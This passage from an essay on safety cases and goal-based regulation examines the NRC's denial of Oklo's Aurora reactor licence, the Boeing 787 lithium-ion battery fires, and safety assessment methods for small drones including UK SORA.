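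Oklo had drawn its list of accidents from sources including experience with metal-fuelled fast reactors, expert opinion on similar concepts, and the standard accidents of water-cooled plants. These are sensible starting points, but they mostly cover accidents that someone has already thought of. The NRC was particularly interested in equipment unique to Aurora.

Here the staff passed on advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews safety questions for the NRC. Four weeks earlier, in a letter about future rules for advanced reactors, the committee had recommended that applicants make up for gaps in knowledge about novel designs by searching systematically for what could go wrong and how it might begin, with "no preconceptions that could limit the creative process". The staff suggested some ways to do this. In a failure modes and effects analysis,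 engineers work out how each component could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study, they go through the plant and imagine each flow, temperature or pressure being too high or too low. Oklo could also have set up an independent board to challenge its list.

None of these methods can guarantee that the list is complete, but they let an assessor see which components the engineers considered and repeat part of the search. She can't do that with a list that experts wrote from memory.

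### Fuel, thermometers and shutdown rods

To support its claim of no release, Oklo also needed evidence that the fuel would hold its fission products. Gas collects in small bubbles in metal fuel, and after enough use the bubbles join up and the gas can escape. Oklo said this happens at a burnup of about 1 per cent, when about one in a hundred of the fuel's heavy atoms has split, and that Aurora would stay below that level. The NRC replied that published data from Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a metal-fuelled reactor that ran in Idaho for three decades, appeared to show some release at 1 per cent. It asked Oklo for data to justify its assumption.

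Oklo concluded that there would be no releases, but it described its evidence more cautiously. It said that decades of data showed the fuel keeping the "vast majority" of fission products at low burnup, and it neglected the small amount that would form at the fuel's surface and escape into the space above. Aurora had other barriers, including a steel can around the fuel, but Oklo didn't rely on them in its analysis or commit to making them leak-tight. Its formal commitment on the fuel concerned how well the metal conducted heat, which helps keep the fuel from melting but isn't a direct test of whether gas leaks out. Oklo could more easily have defended a claim that releases would be small, particularly since the reactor had so little in it to release.

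Another gap concerned temperature measurement. Aurora's shutdown system would infer the fuel's temperature from thermocouples (electrical thermometers) at the cool ends of the heat pipes, rather than measure it directly. The NRC said Oklo could show that this worked reliably, add a different kind of measurement, or analyse what would happen if the reactor lost cooling and did not shut down. Oklo chose the first option. It cited KRUSTY, an experiment with a small heat-pipe reactor in which such thermocouples had responded quickly to changes in the core, and promised three tests on an electrically heated prototype before Aurora started up.

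These were useful tests, but Oklo wanted to exclude a serious accident from its case before anyone had run them. It also pointed out that 342 independent sensors could detect a loss of cooling. The sensors were independent in that one thermocouple could fail without causing another to fail, but they all depended on the same relationship between heat pipe temperature and fuel temperature. If Oklo was wrong about that relationship, all 342 could give the shutdown system a false indication of fuel temperature at once.

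The NRC had similar trouble with how Oklo classified its equipment. Under the rules, "safety-related" equipment is what a plant relies on to shut down the reactor, keep it shut down, or prevent accidents that could expose the public to large doses. It must meet strict quality assurance requirements, from design and purchasing to repair. Mazza (2020), the NRC's project manager, pointed out in *Request for Additional Information Regarding the Oklo Step 1* that Oklo's analysis relied on the trip system and shutdown rods to end the worst accident, so they seemed to fit the definition. Oklo's own definition covered only equipment needed to keep doses outside the site within a legal limit, and on that basis no feature of the reactor was safety-related. Oklo also did not commit to any of the industry's standard codes for design and construction.

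The classification thus depended on the claim that no radioactive material would be released, since little equipment would then be needed to keep doses down. According to the NRC, Oklo's requests for exemptions on emergency planning depended on the same claim. Oklo disagreed, saying it had based the requests mainly on the small amount of radioactive material, and offered to reword the application. But an argument that depends so heavily on one assumption needs very good evidence for it.

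### Denial, and who was to blame

The NRC knew that information was missing when it accepted the application in June 2020. World Nuclear News' *NRC to begin first-of-a-kind licence review* reports that the regulator saw limited precedent for setting consistent standards for such a novel design. The staff invented a two-step review instead of holding the application back until Oklo filled the gaps. They would spend about five months settling the main questions and then set a timetable for everything else.

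They never reached the second step. In December 2020 Oklo asked the NRC to pause, then decided to answer the open questions with two general reports, one on choosing the maximum credible accident and one on classifying equipment. It submitted them in July 2021. The NRC found them too vague to review, held three public meetings to explain what was missing, and received revised versions in October. The NRC's *Topical Report Completeness Determination* on the accident method records that Oklo would accept any combination of the established search techniques, or none, and left each future applicant to justify its choice. Oklo also didn't explain how an applicant should allow for uncertainty about safety features that nobody had used before. It had told the NRC in September that specific steps might not be possible because the method was meant to be generic. But the NRC was waiting to review one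 particular reactor, so Oklo was in effect leaving these decisions to itself as the future applicant.

On 6 January 2022 the NRC denied the application. Its *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) describes much of what Oklo submitted as conceptual, and states that the staff made no finding about whether the design was safe. The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo could apply again.

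NucNet reports that Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, later said the company had answered every request promptly. The NRC's *Combined License Application Documents for Aurora* partly supports him, since it shows that Oklo replied by the end of October to four sets of questions from September 2020. The NRC's complaint was about the content of the replies. For example, when the NRC staff asked Oklo to demonstrate that it had considered a comprehensive range of accidents, Oklo referred them to a summary of its method and a spreadsheet that it had already uploaded, and proposed no change to its application.

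Novelty caused some of the trouble. Oklo told POWER, a trade magazine, that the first application of its kind gave everyone many new things to learn. The rules suited other reactors, and the NRC was improvising too. But most of what the NRC asked for required only existing knowledge. Engineers had used the recommended search techniques for decades. Oklo had even taken part in a trial of a method for choosing accidents and classifying equipment in reactors without water cooling, but then based its application on its own method. The NRC endorsed the method from the trial in June 2020. Oklo also changed the design after its early meetings with the NRC's staff, so some of their advice no longer applied.

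Poor preparation therefore explains more of the denial than novelty does, although this account rests largely on the regulator's version of events. It's unclear whether a better argument would have succeeded. The fuel data, for example, might have ruled out a claim of zero release however well Oklo prepared. The denial also can't test Leveson's worry about hazards nobody has listed, because Oklo never built that version of Aurora. It does show that an assessor can refuse an unconvincing safety case without having to prove that the design is dangerous.

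### A permit for another unfamiliar reactor

Kairos Power, another Californian company, had more success with a design that was at least as unusual. In 2021 it applied to build Hermes, a test reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that would be cooled by molten fluoride salt and produce 35 megawatts of heat but no electricity. The NRC issued a construction permit in December 2023, its first in more than fifty years for a reactor not cooled by water.

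The fuel was the strongest part of the case. Hermes would use TRISO particles, which are grains of uranium fuel about the size of poppy seeds, coated in several layers of carbon and silicon carbide that hold in the fission products. The Energy Department had spent years irradiating such particles, heating them in furnaces to 1,600°C and above, and measuring what leaked. Kairos could use extensive test data for its most important barrier, even though nobody had run a reactor quite like Hermes. The salt also helped because it works at low pressure, boils far above its operating temperature and absorbs some of what escapes from the fuel.

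Kairos also made a more modest claim than Oklo. It analysed a hypothetical accident under conditions worse than it expected, assumed that some radioactive material would escape, and calculated that the dose at the edge of the site would still be below the legal limit. An assessor could accept this claim without believing that every barrier would work perfectly.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Oklo, which wanted a single licence to build and operate and so had to supply a complete design. Kairos applied for a construction permit under Part 50, which needs only a preliminary design. The applicant may leave some safety questions open if it describes a research programme that should answer them before construction ends, and it must still apply for an operating licence. Kairos had also sent the NRC separate reports on topics such as design principles and the coolant before it applied. So the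 staff could accept a limited argument at first and ask for more later.

### Part 53 and probabilities without a record

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. Those rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, more than a year and a half before the end-of-2027 deadline. Applicants can still use Parts 50 and 52 instead. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls Part 53 less prescriptive than either.

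The NRC describes Part 53 as technology-inclusive, performance-based and risk-informed. The first two terms mean that it requires safety results that any kind of reactor could achieve and gives developers more freedom in how to achieve them, which makes it a form of goal-based regulation. "Risk-informed" means that estimates of how likely accidents are, and how much harm they would do, help to decide what the developer must analyse and protect. The main tool for this is probabilistic risk assessment. The version of Part 53 that the NRC proposed in 2024 required developers to carry out such an assessment and use it, together with other accepted methods, to choose which accidents to analyse, classify equipment and check that there were enough backups.

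The industry method that Oklo tried and then dropped works in a similar way. It sorts possible accidents into three groups by how often a plant is expected to have them: at least once in 100 years, between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and between once in 10,000 and about once in two million years. The more frequent an accident is, the less harm it is allowed to do.

A simple example shows where the numbers come from. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years, and its shutdown system fails once in every 10,000 times that it has to act. The two together should then happen

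0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 times a year,

or once in 100,000 years. For a water-cooled plant, the analyst can take both inputs largely from the records of many similar plants. For a new design, the developer may have only tests. If the shutdown system works 1,000 times out of 1,000, the rule of thumb from the clifftop example shows only that it fails less than about three times in a thousand. The accident could then happen up to 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.0003 times a year, or about once in 3,300 years, thirty times as often as the first estimate. It would also have moved into a more frequent group, where stricter limits on harm apply.

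Shared causes of failure can matter even more. If three sensors each fail once in a thousand times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion times. But if one failure in twenty comes from something that disables all three, such as a calibration mistake, all three fail together about once in 20,000 times, which is 50,000 times as often. Engineers who run familiar equipment have some idea how common such shared failures are, but the developer of a new kind of sensor has to guess or borrow a figure from something similar.

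Even for old designs, there is too little operating experience to check the final results, because the world's power reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years in all. An assessment of a new plant may also rely on guesses where one of an established plant would use the known records of its components. Such an assessment also omits any accident that nobody thought to include, so the advisory committee's advice about searching for possible accidents is especially important to Part 53.

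The method is still useful for new reactors. Engineers using it have to trace how one failure leads to another, and they can vary the uncertain numbers to find which matter most and test those parts first. The estimates are good for comparing two versions of a design, since many of the errors will affect both. They are much less convincing as proof that a new reactor narrowly meets a numerical acceptance criterion.

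*Application of Objectives-Driven Assurance Cases to System Development* (Youngblood, Everett and Dezfuli, 2022) suggests that reactor licensing could borrow from work at NASA. NASA increasingly buys spacecraft from companies instead of developing them itself, and its safety office has been working on assurance cases as a way for NASA and its suppliers to agree on what the supplier will show at each stage. The supplier would have to show that it understands the hazards, manages safety well and has made the system as safe as reasonably practicable. It would also have to leave some allowance for hazards it hasn't found. For truly novel systems, Youngblood and colleagues want the case to include a commitment to study operating experience, so that small faults can reveal possible accidents the original analysis missed.

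They accept that the safety case will be incomplete when the reactor starts up, which seems more realistic than demanding a full list of hazards in advance. But they offer no evidence that this approach makes reactors safer, and they warn that having a document called a safety case is not enough. A commitment to learn from small faults also helps little if the first serious fault does great harm, so the approach best suits a small or isolated reactor.

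Under Part 53, Oklo would have avoided some argument about rules for water-cooled plants, but its application would still have lacked a search for possible accidents and data on the fuel. A developer also has to explain more when it is freer to choose its method.

### The British alternative

Britain lets a reactor designer put its safety case to the regulators before anyone applies to build at a particular site. In this voluntary process, called Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation examines safety and security while the environmental regulators examine waste and discharges. The process now has three steps, in which the regulators agree on the scope, look for fundamental problems that could rule the design out, and then examine the details. A designer can learn of a serious flaw in its argument before a customer commits money to construction. A successful design still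 needs a site licence.

The British process can take a long time. Westinghouse, an American company, received interim acceptance for its AP1000 reactor in 2011 with 51 issues still open, and received final acceptance only in 2017, after a break of several years. The NRC's two-step review of Aurora was a hurried version of the same idea, and Oklo might have done better with a stage meant for incomplete arguments. But the four designs that had completed the British process by 2022 were all water-cooled, so their success doesn't show how well the process would handle a reactor like Aurora.

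### Oklo returns by two routes

Oklo began preparing a new application in 2022 and sent the NRC papers on several of the subjects that had caused trouble, including how to identify the events that start accidents. The NRC now describes a reactor cooled by liquid metal that generates up to 75 megawatts of electricity, fifty times as much as the first Aurora. Oklo can no longer rely as heavily on the reactor's small size, but it has more experience to draw on. The NRC notes that, in a report on its main design criteria, Oklo used the agency's guidance for reactors without water cooling and cited two earlier government reactors with sodium coolant. One of them was Experimental Breeder Reactor II, whose fuel data the NRC had used against the company in 2020.

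The NRC approved that report in the spring of 2026. According to Oklo (2026), the review took less than half the usual time. Approval of the criteria doesn't show that the reactor meets them, and Oklo still needs an NRC licence for commercial operation.

Meanwhile, Oklo has found another way to start building. In May 2025 President Trump signed several orders to speed up nuclear power, and the Energy Department set up a pilot programme in which it, rather than the NRC, authorises test reactors. The department wanted at least three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. It chose 11 projects, two of them Oklo's (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). In June 2026 the department approved Aurora's preliminary safety analysis, which covers hazards, accidents and the planned safety controls (World Nuclear News, *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor*, 2026). In July, about three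 weeks after the target date, it cleared Oklo to load fuel and start up a different reactor, the Groves Isotope Test Reactor in Texas (World Nuclear News, *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor*, 2026).

The Energy Department still requires a safety argument, but the department, rather than the NRC, now assesses it. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to the NRC. The Energy Department now selects pilot projects, sets a target date for them and decides whether they are safe enough to run. The department has long authorised its own reactors, and its engineers may be just as competent as the NRC's, but they have to judge projects that their employer has publicly promised to deliver.

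The NRC is also under pressure. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes Part 53 as part of a "wholesale revision" of the regulations that Executive Order 14300, one of the 2025 orders, required. The order also set an 18-month limit for deciding applications to build and operate new reactors. It cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires and directed it to focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. Unfamiliar accidents should still qualify, but a smaller committee will have less time to look for them. A deadline can keep a regulator from delaying needlessly, but it can also make refusal harder when an applicant is slow to supply information, as Oklo was.

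The two routes may soon connect. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes a proposed rule that would let applicants, in certain circumstances, use earlier authorisations and testing by the Energy Department or the military when they apply to the NRC. This could help make up for a lack of operating experience, since a test reactor at a remote site can show how fuel, sensors and coolant behave before a company builds dozens of reactors. But the benefit comes from the test results, and a reactor can be authorised before there are any. If the NRC gives weight to the authorisation itself, an error that the Energy Department missed under its own deadline could pass into a commercial licence without a second assessor looking for it.

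## Lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787

Leveson cites civil aviation's safety record as evidence in favour of prescriptive rules. The batteries on the Boeing 787 are an example of how the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), handled a new technology that those rules did not cover.

Most of the FAA's battery rules for airliners dated from 1965, when the agency reworded some older ones. As small aircraft came to use more nickel-cadmium batteries, more of these failed or caught fire, and the FAA added two requirements in 1977 and 1978. Large lithium-ion batteries had no such history in airliners when Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it wanted to put them on the 787.

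Under American law, if the existing rules don't adequately cover a "novel or unusual" design feature, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that feature on that model of aircraft. They should give the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) on crashworthiness, for example, dealt with the carbon-fibre plastic in the 787's fuselage.

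The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) for the batteries drew on experience from other industries, including mobile phones and electric cars. Lithium-ion batteries were more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a hot cell produces more and more heat until it bursts or burns. Some also contained a flammable liquid.

Most of the nine conditions specified results that the design had to achieve. Under the second, the design "must preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure." Others required that dangerous amounts of explosive or toxic gas not build up in the aircraft, and that heat from a short circuit not endanger its structure or essential systems. A few required particular methods, such as an automatic system to control charging. None specified how Boeing should test whether one failing cell would cause its neighbours to fail.

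The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, was the only body whose comments the FAA discussed. It wanted the FAA to make clear that a battery fire was unacceptable in any situation. The FAA replied that its requirements were already intended to prevent such fires and issued the conditions unchanged.

### Boeing's assumption

Boeing hired the French company Thales to design part of the electrical system, and Thales hired GS Yuasa, a Japanese manufacturer, to make the batteries. The 787 had two large batteries of the same model, each with eight cells in an aluminium case. The main battery powered selected equipment, and the other started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail.

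The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the safety argument in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Boeing's assessment of September 2009 distinguished two battery hazards. A battery that released smoke and fire could destroy the aircraft, so this had to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A battery that released gas or smoke without fire was less dangerous, so the limit was once in ten million flight hours.

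Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and it required several protections against overcharging. It listed a short circuit inside a cell as a possible cause of smoke, but assumed that only the damaged cell would vent (burst open and release its contents), that the other seven would stay intact, and that nothing would burn. Boeing did not state this assumption in its assessment or explain why it should hold in all conditions.

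The main evidence was a development test from November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged battery. Smoke came out of the cell and the case, and the neighbouring cells grew hotter but did not vent. The FAA had not required this test. The battery was an early version with a different arrangement of vents, and its case was not electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft. The test took place at the temperature of a typical flight, about 10 to 15°C, but the battery was approved for use at up to 70°C. The three companies told the NTSB that there had been other nail tests, but they had no records of them.

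There were also warnings during development. In the same month as the nail test, a 787 battery caught fire while the charger's manufacturer was charging it. Investigators suspected that one cell had short-circuited internally and that at least one other cell had then overcharged. In July 2009 a cell vented in another laboratory, probably because of an internal short circuit, but the failure did not spread. The FAA knew about both events, and after each one the companies changed the design to prevent the kind of charging they thought had contributed.

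Boeing based its estimate of how often cells would vent on a different product. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had vented or failed in any other way. From this, Boeing concluded that cell venting would occur in a 787 battery about once in ten million flight hours.

The sample may well have been large enough. Running continuously, 14,000 cells would take three months to complete the 30 million failure-free hours needed to support that rate for a single cell, and about two years to support it for a battery of eight cells. The weakness was in the comparison between the two products, which millions more hours of industrial use would not have fixed. Industrial cells on the ground don't go through changes of altitude, for example, and the NTSB found no documented analysis of how the loads and surroundings on an aircraft would differ.

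### How the reviewers missed it

Both Boeing and the FAA reviewed the assessment. Some of the reviewers were Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA, though only the FAA could certify the aircraft. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed that the assessment left out the worst result of a short circuit, and the FAA did not ask for a test in which a cell went into thermal runaway.

The NTSB blamed this partly on missing links between documents. Boeing and the FAA had agreed on a list of analyses and tests, but no document connected each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions, design requirements and test results. An engineer checking the second condition could not easily see that compliance depended on the assumption that a failed cell would not affect its neighbours. Investigators found no discussion of this assumption in the available minutes of the monthly meetings between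 Boeing and the FAA.

In the clifftop owner's table, this would be like filling in the claims and evidence but leaving most of the middle column blank. The NTSB thought that a clear link between the documents would probably have revealed the missing test. That judgment is easier to make after a fire, and a reviewer who had seen the assumption might have accepted the nail test as sufficient. But she could at least have asked why there was only one documented test and why it was done at 10 to 15°C.

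The draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it was using told manufacturers to identify and justify their assumptions, and to build extra caution into the analysis or design where they could not fully justify an important one. Boeing could have followed this guidance by assuming that the failure would spread and designing the installation to cope.

The 787 also complicates the argument that the developer is best placed to judge a new design. The FAA treated Boeing as the developer, but much of the knowledge about the cells belonged to GS Yuasa, a subcontractor of Boeing's subcontractor Thales. Boeing relied on Thales to audit GS Yuasa. The FAA had not audited GS Yuasa before 2013 because it regarded the battery as a redundant system that the aircraft could manage without, and so did not class it as critical. That reasoning made sense for a loss of power but not for the risk of fire, since a redundant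 battery can still start one.

### Two failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston. The passengers and crew had already left the aircraft, which had flown for only 169 hours. A mechanic saw heavy smoke coming from the auxiliary power unit's battery and two small flames at its electrical connector. Firefighters took about an hour and forty minutes to bring the fire under control, and one of them suffered a minor burn.

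On 16 January the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 that had climbed above 32,000 feet on its way to Tokyo. The pilots received a smoke warning and made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, where four passengers were slightly hurt on the evacuation slides. Both Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s that day. The FAA ordered American operators to ground theirs until they had modified the battery system or taken other action that it approved, and authorities elsewhere grounded the aircraft too.

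The NTSB concluded that a short circuit inside one cell started the Boston fire and that thermal runaway spread to the other seven. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought the Takamatsu failure probably began the same way. Nobody found out what caused the short circuits. NTSB investigators saw wrinkled electrodes and airborne welding debris at GS Yuasa's factory. The scanning equipment there might not have detected either in a finished cell. French investigators, who took part because Thales was French, objected that no one had shown that such defects caused the failure.

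Both safety boards had the nail test repeated under other conditions. The NTSB commissioned two tests from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, and the Japanese board carried out three.

| Test | Temperature | Case grounded? | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10–15°C | No | No |
| UL | About 11–14°C | Yes | No |
| UL | 70°C | No | Yes, to all the cells |
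| Japanese board | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese board | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese board | 70°C | Yes | Yes |

The original result was probably genuine, since UL also saw no spread at a similar temperature. But the failure could spread when the battery was hotter, and the two tests at 30°C suggest that grounding the case mattered too. Six tests are too few to separate these effects properly, but they show that a single test in one set of conditions could not support a claim about every flight.

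Boeing took the 70°C limit from the older nickel-cadmium batteries used on other aircraft. UL's measurements suggested that the 787's cells began to heat themselves below that limit, at about 62°C. The French investigators replied that the instrument could not reliably detect such slow heating, and that its measurements were meaningful only from 85°C. Whoever was right, the companies had not established the temperature at which the danger began, because GS Yuasa had set its safe temperature by heating cells until they vented. Those tests may have been too short to reveal slower damage.

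### Prediction and outcome

By the day of the second failure, the 50 aircraft in service had flown 51,662 hours, not counting about 6,000 hours of flight tests. At one venting in ten million hours, the expected number was

51,662 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.005.

Two failures occurred. If failures came at random at the predicted rate, the chance of two or more in that time would be about one in 75,000.

This calculation applies the predicted rate to each aircraft. If the rate applied to each battery, the expected number would double to about 0.01, because every 787 had two. The most generous reading is one venting per ten million hours for each of the sixteen cells. The expected number would then be about 0.08, and the chance of two or more failures would still be only about one in 300.

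Two events are too few to establish the true rate, but they suggest one failure in about 26,000 flight hours, almost 400 times the prediction for each aircraft. That rate is probably too high because the count stops on the day of a failure. Even so, the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is one failure in about 210,000 hours, nearly fifty times the prediction. The calculation also assumes that failures are random and independent, and two batteries of the same design might share a fault or a trigger. Both aircraft were based in Tokyo in winter, and investigators suspected that cold weather played a part. But such a shared cause would be another reason to doubt the predicted rate, which was taken from industrial cells.

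The predicted rate covered the venting of a cell, which happened in both incidents, so both can fairly be counted against it. It did not cover failures that spread through the battery or started a fire. Boeing had a separate limit for fires of one in a billion flight hours, but applied it only to overcharging, the one cause it recognised. Boeing assumed that a short circuit would not lead to a fire, so it never estimated how often that would happen. The Boston fire therefore shows a gap in the safety argument that correcting the venting rate would not have filled.

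### A steel box

The FAA approved Boeing's changes in April 2013, and an order requiring them took effect on 26 April, 100 days after the grounding. Boeing added insulation between the cells, changed the charger and tightened its manufacturing checks. It also put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft.

In January 2014 one of the redesigned batteries failed on a parked 787 in Japan. According to preliminary findings, a single cell had overheated and vented, and the enclosure had contained the escaped liquid. Cells could evidently still fail after the redesign, but this failure did much less damage than the earlier ones.

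The remedy was largely a prescriptive rule, since the FAA's order told airlines which parts to install. The NTSB noted that the steel enclosure went beyond what the special conditions required. The FAA could have required some kind of fireproof enclosure in 2007 without knowing why cells fail or how far a failure would spread. That requirement would have added weight and might have proved unnecessary, but it would not have depended on one test with a nail. A crude rule might have worked better than a goal here, because everyone already knew that fire and smoke should be kept away from people and equipment.

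The FAA had a large body of prescriptive rules, but they did not cover what was new about the 787's batteries, so it set goals and asked the manufacturer for evidence, much as a safety case regime would. Peter Ladkin made a similar point in his exchange with Leveson, citing the batteries as a case where the FAA and the manufacturer negotiated the goal and the manufacturer chose the evidence. Leveson could fairly reply that the result supports her warning against setting goals before engineers can tell whether a design meets them. In 2014 the NTSB was still asking the FAA to work with experts on the best way to simulate an internal short circuit.

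But Boeing could have discovered in 2006, with the test method it had, that its assumption was unsafe. Investigators later did so by driving the same kind of nail into a hotter battery or one with a grounded case. Boeing had listed the hazard, and the necessary tests were practical before the aircraft entered service. So the failure was due more to an untested assumption than to a limit on what engineers could know. This example can't show whether a formal safety case would have prevented the failure, because someone would have had to write the assumption down and an assessor would have had to doubt it.

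### The standard that followed

In 2006 the FAA set up a committee under RTCA, a body that writes technical standards for aviation, to develop a standard for permanently installed rechargeable lithium batteries. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa were members. In 2008 the committee issued the standard, DO-311, which covered the design, certification, production and use of such batteries. The FAA came to accept it as one way of meeting special conditions like those for the 787. Later manufacturers could work from a common set of requirements instead of devising all their own tests.

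DO-311 came too late for the special conditions and for the tests that the 787's battery passed in June 2007. It existed before the companies redesigned the battery in October 2009, repeated those tests in 2010 and obtained certification for the aircraft in August 2011, so they could have used it for the later work. But it might not have prevented the fires. After the Boston incident, the FAA said it was helping to add a test to DO-311 that forces one cell into thermal runaway through an internal short circuit. The 787's certification had not included that test.

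The NTSB welcomed the revision but worried that a standard for the battery alone could overlook how the battery is installed. The nail tests support this concern, since grounding the case appeared to affect whether a failure spread. The FAA also continued to need special conditions. Its *Special Conditions* (2017) for another version of the 787 covered non-rechargeable lithium batteries, a different type from those that failed in 2013.

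## Small drones: from individual safety cases to a standard method

American flight rules require pilots to look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them. This rule, known as "see and avoid", assumes that the pilot is in the aircraft. A drone's pilot is on the ground and, once the drone is out of sight, can't see what else is near it. Other aviation rules also suited drones poorly, since many exist to protect people on board. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, calls the traditional processes too burdensome for drones and "not fit for purpose".

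The FAA had written new goals for the 787's batteries, but for drones it kept the old goal of avoiding other aircraft and let operators propose new ways to meet it. Operators normally had to post observers on the ground or in a second aircraft that followed the drone. Anyone who wanted to do something else had to submit a safety case.

### Radar instead of eyes

In 2013 NASA flew drones from Oliktok Point, on the north coast of Alaska, to study the edge of the Arctic sea ice. Conditions were so harsh that the team relied on an air-defence radar rather than observers. *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations* describes the resulting safety case, which Denney, Pai and colleagues believe was the first to be approved for civil drones using ground radar in American airspace.

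The drones had to cross 16 nautical miles of American airspace, in a corridor one mile wide, before they reached international airspace. The central claim was that the radar would detect an approaching aircraft early enough for the drone to get out of its way. In the worst case, the drone would be halfway along, eight miles from either end. Flying at 70 knots into a headwind, it would need

8 ÷ 70 × 3,600 ≈ 411.4 seconds

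to leave the corridor, plus 30 seconds if it had to turn round. The team assumed that the other aircraft was flying at 250 knots, faster than most of the local traffic it was worried about. In 441.4 seconds that aircraft would cover

250 × 441.4 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 30.7 nautical miles.

With another mile added for safety, the radar had to detect aircraft out to about 31.7 miles from each end of the corridor. Its specified range of 40.5 miles would have left a comfortable margin at the southern end, where it stood. The team then flew a light aircraft around the site and found that the actual range was 33 miles. At that range, an intruder flying at 250 knots would cross the margin in about 20 seconds instead of about two minutes. The team therefore launched drones only after watching the sky for a set time, seeing no threat and expecting none.

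Boeing had relied on a nail test at one mild temperature. The NASA team tested its main assumption at the actual site, with the kind of aircraft the radar had to detect, and changed the operation when the result was disappointing.

The hazard analysis found five kinds of hazard and 26 scenarios that could end in a collision. The team rated all five kinds as high risk before adding barriers, which are measures that prevent or reduce harm from a hazard.

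| Hazard | Main barriers | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The radar fails | Backup power; outbound drones turn back; air traffic control tracks the drone and warns others | High / medium |
| The radar display fails | A second display; the same procedures | Medium |
| The drone loses its control link | Backup links; the drone circles at a set point | Medium |
| A fast aircraft comes from the north, beyond the radar's reach | The drone dashes for the nearer end of the corridor | Medium |
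| An aircraft is directly above the radar, outside its beam | Observers check the sky before take-off | Medium |

The first row is odd because the team also said that high risks were unacceptable, and it didn't reconcile the two in its account. If the radar failed while a drone was flying home through the corridor, the drone would carry on while the crew alerted air traffic control. The northern gap was also real, because an intruder from due north could be only 17 miles from the corridor, or about four minutes away, when the radar first detected it, and the drone might need seven minutes. The team argued that such an aircraft was very unlikely, since it would have to ask permission to enter American airspace and controllers would then warn it.

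The team had little data on local traffic, so it described likelihoods in words. It assumed that fast cargo aircraft would keep to their usual routes and that training had dealt with human error. Even so, the FAA approved the case.

The operating conditions made up for much of the uncertainty. Few aircraft flew in the area, only one drone used the corridor at a time, and it flew in clear weather, so other pilots had a chance of seeing it. An operator near a busy city could have used the same calculation but would have faced more air traffic. The team also planned to record traffic during the mission and correct its assumptions.

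### Britain's operating safety cases

Judging each operation separately takes skilled staff, and they may disagree. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, complained that the FAA's approach relied too heavily on subjective evaluations.

Britain had a similar problem. Operators whose flights were too risky for the basic rules, but not risky enough to need full certification, wrote an Operating Safety Case for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). Its three volumes were an operations manual, a description of the aircraft, and a risk assessment showing that the risks were tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. sUAS News' *Has UK SORA Made Drone Safety Better* (2026), an anonymous attack on the system that followed, concedes that the old system could be inconsistent and depended heavily on the quality of the applicant's case.

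The CAA first standardised the simplest operations. Under *CAP 722H* (2023), it assesses a common type of operation once and publishes the conditions for flying it. An operator who accepts them doesn't have to make a full safety case. In April 2024 the CAA put one such scheme online and let operators declare their own compliance, which cut the average processing time from 14 days to 30 minutes.

For less routine flights, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) replaced the Operating Safety Case on 23 April 2025. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities, wrote the original method, and the CAA adapted it. In its *UK Specific Operations Risk Assessment (UK SORA) Consultation* (2024), the CAA promised a more structured and less ambiguous assessment, with clearer requirements. In its *Digitising Specific Category Operations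 (DiSCO) project overview*, it also promised consistency, faster approval of simple applications and the capacity to handle growing demand.

Lower fees were not on that list. According to sUAS News, a standard Operating Safety Case cost £2,185 in 2024/25 and £625 to renew. In 2026/27 a SORA application costs between £2,422 and £17,300, and the authorisation lasts a year. The CAA may charge £346 for each extra hour of assessment. The fixed fees equal 7, 11, 30, 40 and 50 hours at that rate, which suggests how much work the CAA expects to do. The riskier applications evidently still need a lot of human judgement.

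### One flight through SORA

Suppose an operator wants to use a drone to inspect power lines near a village. The drone is 0.9 metres across and can fly at up to 20 metres per second. Part of the route is out of the pilot's sight.

The operator starts with ground risk. She maps where the drone will fly, adds room for it to stray and recover, and then adds a buffer where it should come down if she loses control. The most densely populated part of this whole area determines the ground risk class. These are some of the values in the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*:

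| Maximum people per km² | Drone up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Drone up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Drone up to 8 m, 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
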